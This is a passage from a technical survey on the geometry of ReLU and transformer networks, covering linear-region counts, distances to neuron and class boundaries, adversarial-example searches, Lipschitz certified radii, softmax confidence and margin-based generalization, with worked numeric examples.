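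Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, add random noise to every bias, which makes the boundaries move about, and calculate the average surface area of boundary per unit of volume around an input. If the noise has standard deviation σ, each neuron that can affect the output contributes approximately

‖∇z‖ × (1/(σ√(2π))) × exp(−z²/(2σ²))

The sum of these contributions, averaged over the data and the noise, is the local complexity. The noise moves a neuron's boundary by a typical distance of σ/‖∇z‖, and the neuron's contribution is the height of a bell curve with that standard deviation at the estimated distance to the boundary. With σ = 1, for example, the formula gives 0.24 for the third neuron at (3, 1) and 0.17 for u, if we ignore whether they can affect the output. The value for u is smaller even though its boundary is closer,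 because the noise moves that boundary less.

This measure depends on each neuron's arbitrary scale. Doubling the third neuron's weights and bias, and halving its outgoing weight to compensate, lowers its contribution from 0.24 to 0.11. Humayun and colleagues' count depends only on signs, so this rescaling would not change it. A fall in Patel and Montúfar's measure could therefore partly reflect smaller weights. They found the measure was typically lower in networks trained with more weight decay, which could be due to either effect.

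*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures distances from each neuron's hyperplane in the activation space of the layer below. This avoids calculating gradients. However, these distances can disagree with those in input space, as they do for u, and they depend on the scale of the earlier neurons.

#### Changes during training

In an early measurement, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) calculated upper limits on the number of regions around individual training points and found that boundaries tended to move away from the points during training (*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*). Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity usually fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, then fell again. In a network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second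 fall began after about 10,000 training steps, or 2,000 passes through the data.

This may explain why Hanin and Rolnick saw only two phases. They followed their networks for 20 passes through MNIST. The distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell, which matches the first fall and the rise in local complexity. They probably stopped too early to see the last phase.

During the last phase, local complexity fell around random points as well as around training and test images. To find out where the boundaries had gone, Humayun and colleagues calculated every boundary in a plane through three training images. Many had gathered near the class boundary, leaving large regions around the images. They call this region migration, and also report it in small language models. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values using averages over a batch of examples, weakened the effect.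 They argue that it does so by pulling boundaries towards the training data. They do not know why the migration happens so late.

Patel and Montúfar saw a similar late fall with their own measure, again with four layers of 200 neurons and 1,000 MNIST images. They also proved that local complexity is limited by the local rank, which is the number of independent directions in which a layer's pre-activations can change when the input moves slightly. So a network whose layers respond to only a few directions has fewer boundaries near the data, provided its gradients don't become steeper. Local rank and local complexity fell together in their simplest experiment, but the relationship was more complicated on other datasets. They left open a full explanation of the training dynamics.

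An average over all directions can hide changes that cancel out. Özkan and Hirsch instead counted how many times neurons switched along straight segments between pairs of examples in a standard breast tumour dataset. After training, the count fell along segments between examples of the same class and rose along segments between different classes, which fits with boundaries gathering between the classes. The count doesn't depend on a choice of neighbourhood size or noise level.

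They also derived what the count should be before training, so that there is something to compare it with. For a wide network with a single input t, the average number of switches per neuron per unit of length in layer ℓ approaches

s / (π(s² + t²))

With the standard He initialization for ReLU networks, s is σ_b√(ℓ/2), where σ_b is the standard deviation of the biases. Half of a layer's switches lie between −s and s, so the switches are more spread out in deeper layers. But over the whole line, the formula gives one switch per neuron in every layer, which agrees with the roughly one region per neuron that Hanin and Rolnick found. On the tumour data, a version of the formula accurately predicted the counts before training.

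The training objective also affects the number of regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares classifiers with self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. Many self-supervised networks learn to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, such as a cropped copy and a blurred one. The table gives some results for the regions in a plane through three images.

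| Training method | Uses labels | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy (%) | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 12,817 | 88.0 | 78,178 | 80.1 |
| SimCLR | no | 4,297 | 83.5 | 8,080 | 75.7 |
| MoCo | no | 8,731 | 66.4 | 35,996 | 70.9 |
| SimSiam | no | 3,653 | 79.2 | 10,731 | 75.2 |
| BYOL | no | 3,730 | 67.7 | 20,946 | 76.4 |

Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that training on altered copies merges regions, because the copies come to share activation patterns. They also propose using region counts to indicate how good a network's representations are. The table supports this only weakly. On MNIST, SimSiam and BYOL have almost the same number of regions but differ in accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and MoCo has twice as many regions as SimCLR but is much less accurate. The classifier is the most accurate network on MNIST, so some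 of its extra regions may be useful.

The shapes of the regions varied much less than their number. On both datasets, the regions averaged between 3.5 and 3.6 edges for every training method, below the limit of four that Gaines and Bi proved for regions in a plane.

### Is Euclidean distance the right one?

The distances so far treat every direction in input space alike, including, for images, directions in which the picture turns into noise. The manifold hypothesis is the common assumption that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. If so, we may want to know how far an input can move along that surface before a neuron switches.

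Tiwari and Konidaris (2023), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, adapt Hanin and Rolnick's results to this case. They keep only the part of each gradient that is parallel to the surface, because the rest doesn't affect how a neuron's value changes as the input moves along the surface. Suppose the data for the example network lie on the horizontal line y = 1. At (3, 1), the gradient of u is (−1, 3), and the part along the line is (−1, 0). Using only that part changes the estimate from 0.63 to 2/1 = 2, which is the exact distance along the line to the boundary of u at (1, 1).

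In high dimensions, the difference can be large. If the data vary in 10 of 784 dimensions and a neuron's gradient points in a random direction, the gradient's component along the data is about √(10/784), or 11%, of its full length. The boundary is then about nine times as far away along the data as it is in a straight line through pixel space. Training could make this distance ratio larger or smaller by turning the gradients away from the data or towards them.

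Tiwari and Konidaris prove that the average distance along the surface is still at least a constant divided by the number of neurons, where the constant depends on the surface's shape and dimension. They tested this with networks of 26 neurons on a circle and a tractrix. The number of regions along each curve stayed close to 26 during training, and it remained proportional to the number of neurons when they placed the circle in spaces with more dimensions.

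For a more realistic case, they trained a network on images of painted faces. They used an image generator to make a sequence of faces that changed gradually from one to another, and compared the path through these images with a straight line between the same endpoints. Regions were less dense along the path of faces. But the training labels were random, so the network had to memorize the images, and a network that learns a real task might behave differently.

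Hanin and Rolnick found that random points and real images are about equally far from the nearest boundary when movement in any direction is allowed. This finding and the previous result could both hold if the boundaries nearest to real images mostly run alongside the data, so that a small step off the data surface crosses them but a step along it does not.

The right distance to use depends on which changes we care about. If someone can alter the pixels freely, every direction matters, though Euclidean distance may still be a poor measure of how large a change is. If each input can change by up to a fixed amount, the local estimate becomes |z| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. For u at (3, 1), this is 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5, and changing both inputs by 0.5, to (2.5, 1.5), reaches the boundary. Croce and colleagues prove that the smallest such estimate is again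 the exact distance to the edge of the region.

Distance along the data is more relevant if we want to know whether a neuron would respond differently to another realistic input, but it is much harder to measure. We would need to know which directions keep an image realistic, and Tiwari and Konidaris note that accurately estimating the shape and dimension of image manifolds is still largely an unsolved problem. A practical compromise is to count switches between pairs of real examples, as Özkan and Hirsch do, although the points in between may not be realistic.

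## Distance to the boundary between classes

A classifier's answer changes only at a class boundary, where the two largest logits tie. We can calculate the distance to that boundary exactly in the last hidden layer, but in practice we can usually only bound it from above and below in input space.

### In the last hidden layer

Each logit is an affine function of the last hidden layer's activation vector h. If class k has weight vector wₖ and bias bₖ, its logit is sₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ. The logit gap between classes i and j is then

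sᵢ − sⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The difference between two class scores, sᵢ − sⱼ, is also affine in h, so the scores are equal on a hyperplane with normal vector wᵢ − wⱼ. The signed distance from h to this hyperplane is (sᵢ − sⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

Consider a classifier with two neurons in its last hidden layer and three classes, whose logits are

- A: 2h₁
- B: h₁ + 1
- C: 2h₁ + 3h₂ − 6

At h = (3, 1), the logits for A, B and C are 6, 4 and 3, so the predicted class is A. The gap between A and B is 2 and the normal vector, (1, 0), has length 1, so their boundary is 2 units away. The gap between A and C is 3, but the normal vector, (0, −3), has length 3, so their boundary is only 1 unit away. The boundary with C is therefore the nearest, although C has the lowest logit.

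To find the nearest class boundary, we calculate this ratio for every other class and take the smallest. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) does this for affine classifiers. This distance is exact in activation space because the region where a class has the highest score is an intersection of half-spaces. Like other distances in activation space, it depends on how training scaled the neurons, and there may be no input that produces the activations at the nearest boundary point.

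### The winning regions form a power diagram

A Voronoi diagram divides a space among a set of centres by assigning each point to the nearest centre. A power diagram also gives each centre cₖ a weight νₖ, and assigns each point h to the centre with the smallest value of ‖h − cₖ‖² − νₖ. Raising a centre's weight enlarges its region and shrinks its neighbours' regions.

The winning regions of a classifier's output layer always form a power diagram. To see why, place each centre at cₖ = wₖ/2 and expand the square:

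‖h − wₖ/2‖² − νₖ = ‖h‖² − wₖ·h + ‖wₖ‖²/4 − νₖ

If νₖ = bₖ + ‖wₖ‖²/4, the right-hand side is ‖h‖² − sₖ. Since ‖h‖² is the same for every class, the class with the smallest value has the largest logit. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applies this result to the output layer of a language model, where each class is a possible next token.

When all the weights νₖ are equal, the power diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram. *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* (2022) gives the condition bₖ = −‖wₖ‖²/4, which makes every νₖ zero. Nothing in ordinary training enforces this condition.

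| Class | Centre | Weight νₖ | Value at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | 1.25 | 7.25 − 1.25 = 6 |
| C | (1, 1.5) | −2.75 | 4.25 + 2.75 = 7 |

The negative weight is not a problem, because we can always make the weights non-negative by adding the same constant to all of them. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) points out that this leaves the regions unchanged.

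A class's centre is not necessarily a prototype of the class, because it can lie outside the class's region. At C's centre, (1, 1.5), the logits are 2, 2 and 0.5, and C's is the lowest. The centres are also not unique, since placing them at wₖ, with weights ‖wₖ‖² + 2bₖ, produces the same regions.

### Classes that cannot win

Some classes have no winning region. Suppose an output layer has no biases and one class's weight vector is a weighted average of the others. For every activation h, that class's logit is the same weighted average of the other logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The weighted averages of a set of points make up their convex hull, so a class whose weight vector lies inside the hull of the others can never have a higher logit than all of them. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves this for the words in a language model's vocabulary.

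With biases, a class whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others can sometimes still have the largest logit. Suppose we add a class D to the example, with weight vector (1.5, 1), which lies inside the triangle formed by the other three and equals (1/6)w_A + (1/2)w_B + (1/3)w_C. The same weighted average of their biases is 0 + 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. If D's bias is −1.5 or lower, D never has the largest logit on its own. If it is −1, D has the largest logit in a small triangle around (1, 2). At that point, the other three logits are all 2 and D's is 2.5.

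Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) note in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that the range of the activations matters when a region is bounded, as this one is. If the network never produces an activation vector in the triangle, D never wins in practice.

The problem can arise when there are many more classes than neurons in the last hidden layer. A typical translation model might have 30,000 word pieces but only about 1,024 neurons in that layer. Grivas and colleagues use linear programming to test whether any activation vector, with each activation between −100 and 100, gives a class a higher logit than every other class.

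The exact test is slow, so a quick search first looks for a point where the class scores highest. The search starts at the class's own weight vector. If another class scores highest there, the search reflects the point across the hyperplane where the two classes tie, and repeats. Only the classes for which this search fails go through the exact test.

Of the 7 language models and 143 translation models that Grivas and colleagues checked, only 13, all translation models, had word pieces that could never get the highest score. These pieces were mostly rare or garbled. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same check found no such words in two transformer language models. These tests can prove that a word piece can never score highest, but a piece that passes may still score highest only for activations that the network doesn't produce.

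### Searching for the boundary in input space

In input space, the class boundary bends wherever it crosses from one linear region to another. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes it as a collection of flat pieces, each lying in one region. For the piece in the input's own region, the paper gives the distance as the logit gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. Like the earlier local distance estimate, which it applies to the logit gap, this formula gives the distance to the piece only if the nearest point on the hyperplane containing the piece lies in the region.

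We can see this by turning the example network into a classifier that outputs "class 1" if u is positive and "class 0" otherwise. At (1.5, 0), the formula gives a distance of 0.73, but the point it leads to is in another region. The nearest point on the boundary piece in the input's own region is (1, −1), 1.12 units away.

DeepFool uses the formula repeatedly to search for the boundary:

1. For each rival class, calculate the logit gap and its gradient at the current point.
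2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient and choose the rival with the smallest result.
3. Move straight to the point where the gap to that rival would be zero if the gradient stayed the same.
4. If the class hasn't changed, repeat from the new point.

The search often ends exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total movement by 2% to cross it.

The first step goes from (1.5, 0) to the point that the local estimate predicts, about (0.79, −0.18), where u is still −0.82. The gradient there is (0, −1), so the second step goes straight down to (0.79, −1), where u is zero. This point is 1.22 units from the start, so the search misses the nearest boundary point, which is 1.11 units away.

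Any point where the class differs gives an upper bound on the distance, because the straight line to it must cross the boundary. DeepFool's estimate is therefore never too small, but it may be much too large. DeepFool also gets stuck wherever the gradient is zero, as at (−2, 2.5), because it has no direction to move in.

The distances DeepFool found were short. On MNIST, moving an image by an average of about 20% of the length of its vector changed the classification by a small convolutional network. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, the average was 0.19%. Inputs altered slightly in a way that changes their classification are called adversarial examples.

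An earlier method, which takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount, needed a 4.7% change on GoogLeNet. So a poor search can make the boundary look about 25 times farther away than a better one. The comparison is a little unfair, because equal changes to all pixels suit a different measure of distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) lists several newer searches for the smallest change, including a 2023 method with a provable limit on its error.

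### Finding the exact distance

To be certain that no closer boundary point exists, we have to check every region that could contain one. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) does this with an algorithm called GeoCert, which keeps a list of the edges of every region it has opened, ordered by distance from the input. At each step it takes the nearest edge. If that edge is part of the class boundary, the search ends. Otherwise it opens the region on the other side and adds that region's edges to the list.

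From (1.5, 0) in the example, the search goes as follows.

| Nearest edge on the list | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3x + 4y = 5 | 0.10 | opens the region with pattern (+, +, +) |
| x = 1 | 0.50 | opens the region with pattern (−, −, +) |
| edges meeting at (1, 0.5) | 0.71 | open the triangle, (+, −, +) |
| class boundary at (1.15, 1.05) | 1.11 | search ends |

The search opens 4 of the network's 13 regions, including the starting region. We can also stop at any row and use its distance as a lower bound on the answer, because no boundary point can be closer than the nearest unexplored edge.

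This method extends that of Croce and colleagues, which stops at the edge of the input's own region. Jordan and colleagues speed up the extended method by using a search like DeepFool to find an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, then ignoring edges farther away than that. They also use quick estimates to identify neurons that can't switch within that distance.

The number of regions, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, still limits the method. The networks that Gaines and Bi studied had hundreds of thousands of regions with only four inputs. In an image classifier, the nearest neuron boundary is often thousandths of a unit away, so even a short distance to the class boundary can span a huge number of regions.

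Other exact methods translate the network into logical constraints or a mixed-integer optimization problem, but these also scale only to fairly small networks. Deciding whether a ReLU network's answer can change within a given distance is NP-complete when we limit the change to each pixel separately, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For most networks, we therefore have to use a lower bound on the distance instead of its exact value.

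### Lower bounds from a Lipschitz constant

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L for every unit that its input moves. If a two-class network has a single score F that is L-Lipschitz, the class boundary, where F is zero, is at least |F(x)|/L away from an input x.

With several classes, the bound is the gap between the two largest logits divided by L√2, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of logits. The gap is the dot product of that vector with one that contains a 1, a −1 and otherwise zeros. This second vector has length √2, so the gap can shrink by at most L√2 per unit of distance. Unlike in the last hidden layer, only the two largest logits are needed, because the bound uses the same maximum rate for every gap.

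The bound is only as good as our value for L. Jordan and colleagues note that calculating the smallest valid L is NP-hard. It is easier to multiply the constants of the layers. The constant is 1 for ReLU, and for a weight matrix it is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

In the example, the first layer stretches vectors by up to √26 ≈ 5.10 and the second by up to √18 ≈ 4.24, so the product is about 21.6. The steepest slope of u is 5. The product is too large because the input direction that the first layer stretches most is not the one to which the second layer responds most, and because ReLU switches some neurons off.

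| Input | DeepFool, before the extra 2% | True distance | Lower bound with L = 5 | Lower bound with L = 21.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| (6, 1) | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.22 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| (−2, 2.5) | none | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Each additional layer can multiply the error, so the bound for an ordinary deep network is usually too small to be useful.

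### Classifiers built to measure distance

We can build the network so that L is 1 instead of estimating L after training. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the weight matrices within this limit. A penalty during training can push the matrices towards orthogonal ones, which preserve length, though it doesn't enforce the limit exactly. A formula can turn unrestricted parameters into a permitted matrix. Or the training algorithm can keep the matrices orthogonal at every step.

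These networks need a training objective that rewards large logit gaps, because a network can satisfy the limit and still place its class boundaries very close to the data. Any gap they achieve guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary, called a certified radius.

Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a logit gap of 10.2 at the image, but the gap falls to zero within about 0.07 units of it. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, so by the formula its logit gap is only 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34. The image is therefore at least three times as far from the 1-Lipschitz network's class boundary as from ResNet-56's, even though the 1-Lipschitz network's logit gap is 30 times smaller.

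#### From a guarantee to a true distance

A certified radius can still be much smaller than the true distance, because a 1-Lipschitz score may rise by less than 1 per unit of distance. The ideal score would be the signed distance to the class boundary, which changes by exactly 1 per unit of distance in the direction of steepest increase. Boczko and Young (2005), in *The Signed Distance Function*, propose learning this function as a basis for two-class classification.

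The signed distance is always 1-Lipschitz, as *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves with the triangle inequality. If x and y are on the same side of the boundary, you can get from x to the boundary by going to y and then taking the shortest route from there, so x is farther from the boundary than y by at most the distance between x and y. If they are on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the segment's length.

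Making the score 1-Lipschitz doesn't limit where the class boundary can be. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that, under a mild technical condition, every two-class classifier has a 1-Lipschitz version that makes the same predictions and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. But an actual network may be unable to represent that version.

If no layer may stretch distances, a ReLU network can underestimate the distance to the boundary. Suppose the class boundary is the single point x = 0 and we want the score |x|. We could compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the weights of the first layer, (1, −1), and the second, (1, 1), can each stretch distances by a factor of √2. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 satisfies the limit but gives |x|/2, half the true distance.

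One solution is to use an activation function that sorts pairs of pre-activations instead of setting the negative ones to zero. Another is to add a layer's input to its output. For example, x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x| and needs only one ReLU. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz networks with such connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. They know of no proof for functions with several outputs.

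*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) applies the idea when training examples come from only one class. The method alternates between generating points outside the class and training a 1-Lipschitz network to separate them from the real examples. The network's output then approximates the signed distance to the edge of the class.

#### Accuracy and certified radii

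Researchers usually evaluate these classifiers by their certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. A certificate guarantees only that the network will give the same answer for nearby inputs, whether or not that answer is right.

Low accuracy has been the main weakness of 1-Lipschitz networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that earlier versions often failed to fit even the training data of small datasets and did much worse on ImageNet. Most had no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt combines orthogonal matrices with shifts that move values between neighbouring positions in an image. Both operations preserve length exactly, which keeps the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants from becoming too loose a bound on the network's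 constant.

Hu and colleagues trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters and report that certified robust accuracy kept improving with size. On ImageNet, it was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy on CIFAR10, though at that rate each further gain needs twice as much additional data as the last.

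The guarantees also depend on correct software. A common method for calculating a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping too early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an attack that exploited such flaws in one certifier. The certifier classified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although the attackers could find adversarial examples within that radius.

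### Why softmax confidence is not distance

Two inputs with the same softmax probability can be at different distances from the class boundary, though people often treat a high probability as a sign that the input is far from it. In the example network, u is −3 at both (1.5, 0) and (−2, 2.5), so the probability of class 0 is 95% at both, but the first input is 1.11 units from the boundary and the second is 0.8. The probability depends on the size of the logit gap, while the distance also depends on how quickly the gap changes as the input moves.

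Confidence can reflect distance if we construct it differently. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius of the resulting classifier as

(σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.64. The vote gives only an estimate of these probabilities, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and each answer requires many runs of the network.

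#### Confidence far from the training data

Even an accurate distance from the boundary doesn't show whether an input resembles the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU classifiers become arbitrarily confident along almost every straight path away from the origin.

The proof relies on the linear regions being convex. A straight path that leaves a convex region can't return to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit is an affine function of the distance travelled. Unless two logits have the same slope, the lead of the fastest-rising logit over the others grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

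In the example network, the path through (1, 1) ends up in the region with pattern (+, +, −), where u = −x + 4y − 4. The probability of class 1 is 88% at (2, 2) and 99.97% at (4, 4). Between these points, the distance from the class boundary grows from 0.63 to 1.94, so a perfect signed distance would also increase.

The theorem requires the logits to have different gradients in the final region. This condition fails in the wedge where all three first-layer neurons are inactive, because both logits are constant there, with u at −3 and the other at zero. Confidence is still high on a path that stays in the wedge, remaining at 95% however far the path goes.

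Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR10. Most of the enlarged images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the test doesn't prove that the same happens with valid images. But the CIFAR10 network was already 83% confident on average for valid noise images, compared with 95% for real test images.

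They then trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the nearby images where confidence was highest. This lowered the CIFAR10 network's average confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, without reducing its accuracy on real images. Multiplying the noise by a large enough factor still produced high confidence, as the theorem predicts, but the median factor needed rose to 45.

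Changing the network's design can prevent high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that if each logit is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training points, all the logits approach zero far away, and the predicted class probabilities become equal. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds an extra class that provably dominates the original classes far from the training data.

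### Do margins predict generalization?

A classifier's margin is the distance from its training examples to the class boundary. If the margin is large, small differences between those examples and new ones should rarely change the classifier's answers, so we might expect networks with large margins to do better on new data. Whether the evidence supports this depends on the space in which we measure the margin.

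*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) measures margins in several layers, normalizes them, and summarizes each layer's margins by their quartiles. A linear regression on these quartiles accurately predicted the difference between a network's training and test accuracy. It did much better than an earlier measure based on margins at the output.

The result was less reliable across a wider range of networks. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) uses the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL) dataset, a collection of trained networks for testing such measures. Margins in input space usually failed to predict which networks generalized better. Margins in hidden layers did better on average but failed on some tasks, even when the distances were calculated more accurately.

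The results for hidden layers also depended on which layers the measure included. The average Kendall rank correlation, which compares two rankings, ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across four ways of choosing the layers. If there are no ties, this means ranking networks by their margins put 68% to 75% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the first hidden layer worked best.

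Input margins may fail to predict generalization because the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real data don't vary. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) restricted the search for the boundary to directions in which the data do vary. The resulting "constrained margins" predicted generalization well on the PGDL dataset and outperformed the other margin measures overall, including those from hidden layers. A network can therefore generalize well even when class boundaries are very close to its images in pixel space, provided the boundaries are far away in the directions in which real images differ.

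## Smooth activations, normalisation and attention in transformers

Most current language models are transformers. They use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, rescale vectors before they reach the neurons, and mix information between tokens. Each of these changes weakens or alters the link between a neuron's value and an input's position relative to a decision boundary.

### The parts of a transformer

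A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it. In the notation of *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, a layer makes two updates to a token's vector h:

h_next = h + (attention update) + (MLP update)

The attention block computes its update from the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes one token at a time and contains the neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron as reading the residual stream by taking dot products with its weight vectors, then writing to it by adding a multiple of an output weight vector. A normalisation step usually rescales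 the stream before each block reads it. After the last layer, an output layer computes a logit for every possible next token.

### Activations without a sharp switch

ReLU multiplies the pre-activation z by 1 if z is positive and by 0 otherwise. Swish, also called SiLU, multiplies z by the sigmoid σ(z). GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *λ-GELU* (2026) describes σ(z) and Φ(z) as soft gates that approximate an on/off decision. It lets a network learn how sharp its gates are, so that the network can be converted to ReLU more easily.

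Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, interpret ReLU as a hard choice between regions and the sigmoid as a soft one. ReLU returns the larger of 0 and z. We can soften this choice in the same way by averaging the two with softmax weights. The weight on z is then eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) = σ(z), and the average is zσ(z), which is Swish. An input near the boundary then counts as partly on each side.

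Swish and GELU have the same sign as z, so the activation still shows which side of the neuron's boundary an input is on. For positive z, both functions increase with z, so we can calculate z from the activation. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that, for negative z, both functions fall to a minimum and then return towards zero as z becomes more negative. The minimum is about −0.278 for Swish, at z = −1.28, and −0.170 for GELU, at z = −0.75.

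Every value between the lowest one and zero therefore has two possible inputs. Swish returns −0.258 for both z = −0.88 and z = −1.76, although the second input is twice as far from the boundary. It returns about −0.00045 for both z = −0.0009 and z = −10, so an activation near zero can mean that the input is almost on the boundary or far beyond it. ReLU loses even more information, but recording the pre-activation avoids the problem with either function.

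No stretch of the GELU curve is straight, so a GELU network generally has no linear regions (regions where it is exactly affine). *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) describes GELU as curved at all points, although its second derivative is zero at z = ±√2. A first-layer neuron's boundary is still a hyperplane, but a later neuron's boundary curves instead of bending at corners.

Replacing ReLU with Swish in the example network changes u at (3, 1) from −2 to −1.32. The distance to the boundary of u falls from 0.63 to about 0.386, and the local distance estimate is 0.391. The estimate is close because the gradient changes little over this distance, but it is no longer guaranteed to be exact for any neuron beyond the first layer.

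Smooth activations also make a neuron's scale less arbitrary. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that Swish and GELU have an intrinsic scale, unlike ReLU. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight changes the network, because Swish(2)/2 is 0.88 while Swish(1) is 0.73. A larger pre-activation now means a more open gate. To get a distance, we still have to divide by the length of the weight vector.

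Swish differs from ReLU by at most 0.278, at z = ±1.28. The ReLU picture therefore describes a single neuron well when its pre-activations are in the tens, but not when they mostly lie between −2 and 2.

### Gated units have two hyperplanes

Many models go further and use gated units. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the gated unit SwiGLU has become standard in open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Each unit has two weight vectors, w_gate and w_in, and computes

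Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

where x is the normalised residual stream. The activation is zero on two hyperplanes, one for each weight vector. To keep the numbers simple, we can borrow two neurons from the example network, with x − 1 as the gate reading and 2 − y as the linear reading.

| Input | Gate reading | Linear reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.76 |
| (3, 3) | 2 | −1 | −1.76 |
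| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −0.27 |
| (0, 3) | −1 | −1 | 0.27 |

The sign of the activation is the same in opposite quarters of the plane, so it doesn't determine which side of either hyperplane the input is on. A single gated unit can therefore solve XOR, which a single ReLU neuron can't. With hyperplanes at x = ½ and y = ½, the gated unit's activation is negative at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and positive at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

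The size of the activation is just as ambiguous, because many pairs of readings can give a product of 1.76. Finding distances requires recording the two readings separately. Dividing each reading by the length of its weight vector gives the normalised vector's signed distance from the corresponding hyperplane.

Even then, the sign of the linear reading is a convention. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing both w_in and the output weight vector w_out leaves the unit's effect unchanged. The gate's sign does matter, because reversing w_out does not cancel a reversal of the gate's weights.

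Gerstner and Schütze also compared w_in with w_out in 12 models. They call units that write roughly the direction they read "enrichment" neurons, and units that write roughly the opposite direction "depletion" neurons. When the gate is open, an enrichment neuron pushes the residual stream away from the hyperplane perpendicular to w_in, whichever side it is on, and a depletion neuron pushes it back toward that hyperplane. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Many units also had nearly perpendicular w_gate and w_in that seemed to represent the same concept, which they call double checking.

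#### Do negative gate readings matter?

The usual focus on large activations leaves out negative pre-activations. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether these matter in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They chose neurons whose pre-activations were distributed very differently from a bell curve. Wherever one of these neurons had a negative gate pre-activation, they set it to zero and changed nothing else. This would have no effect in a ReLU network, because ReLU already turns negative values into zero.

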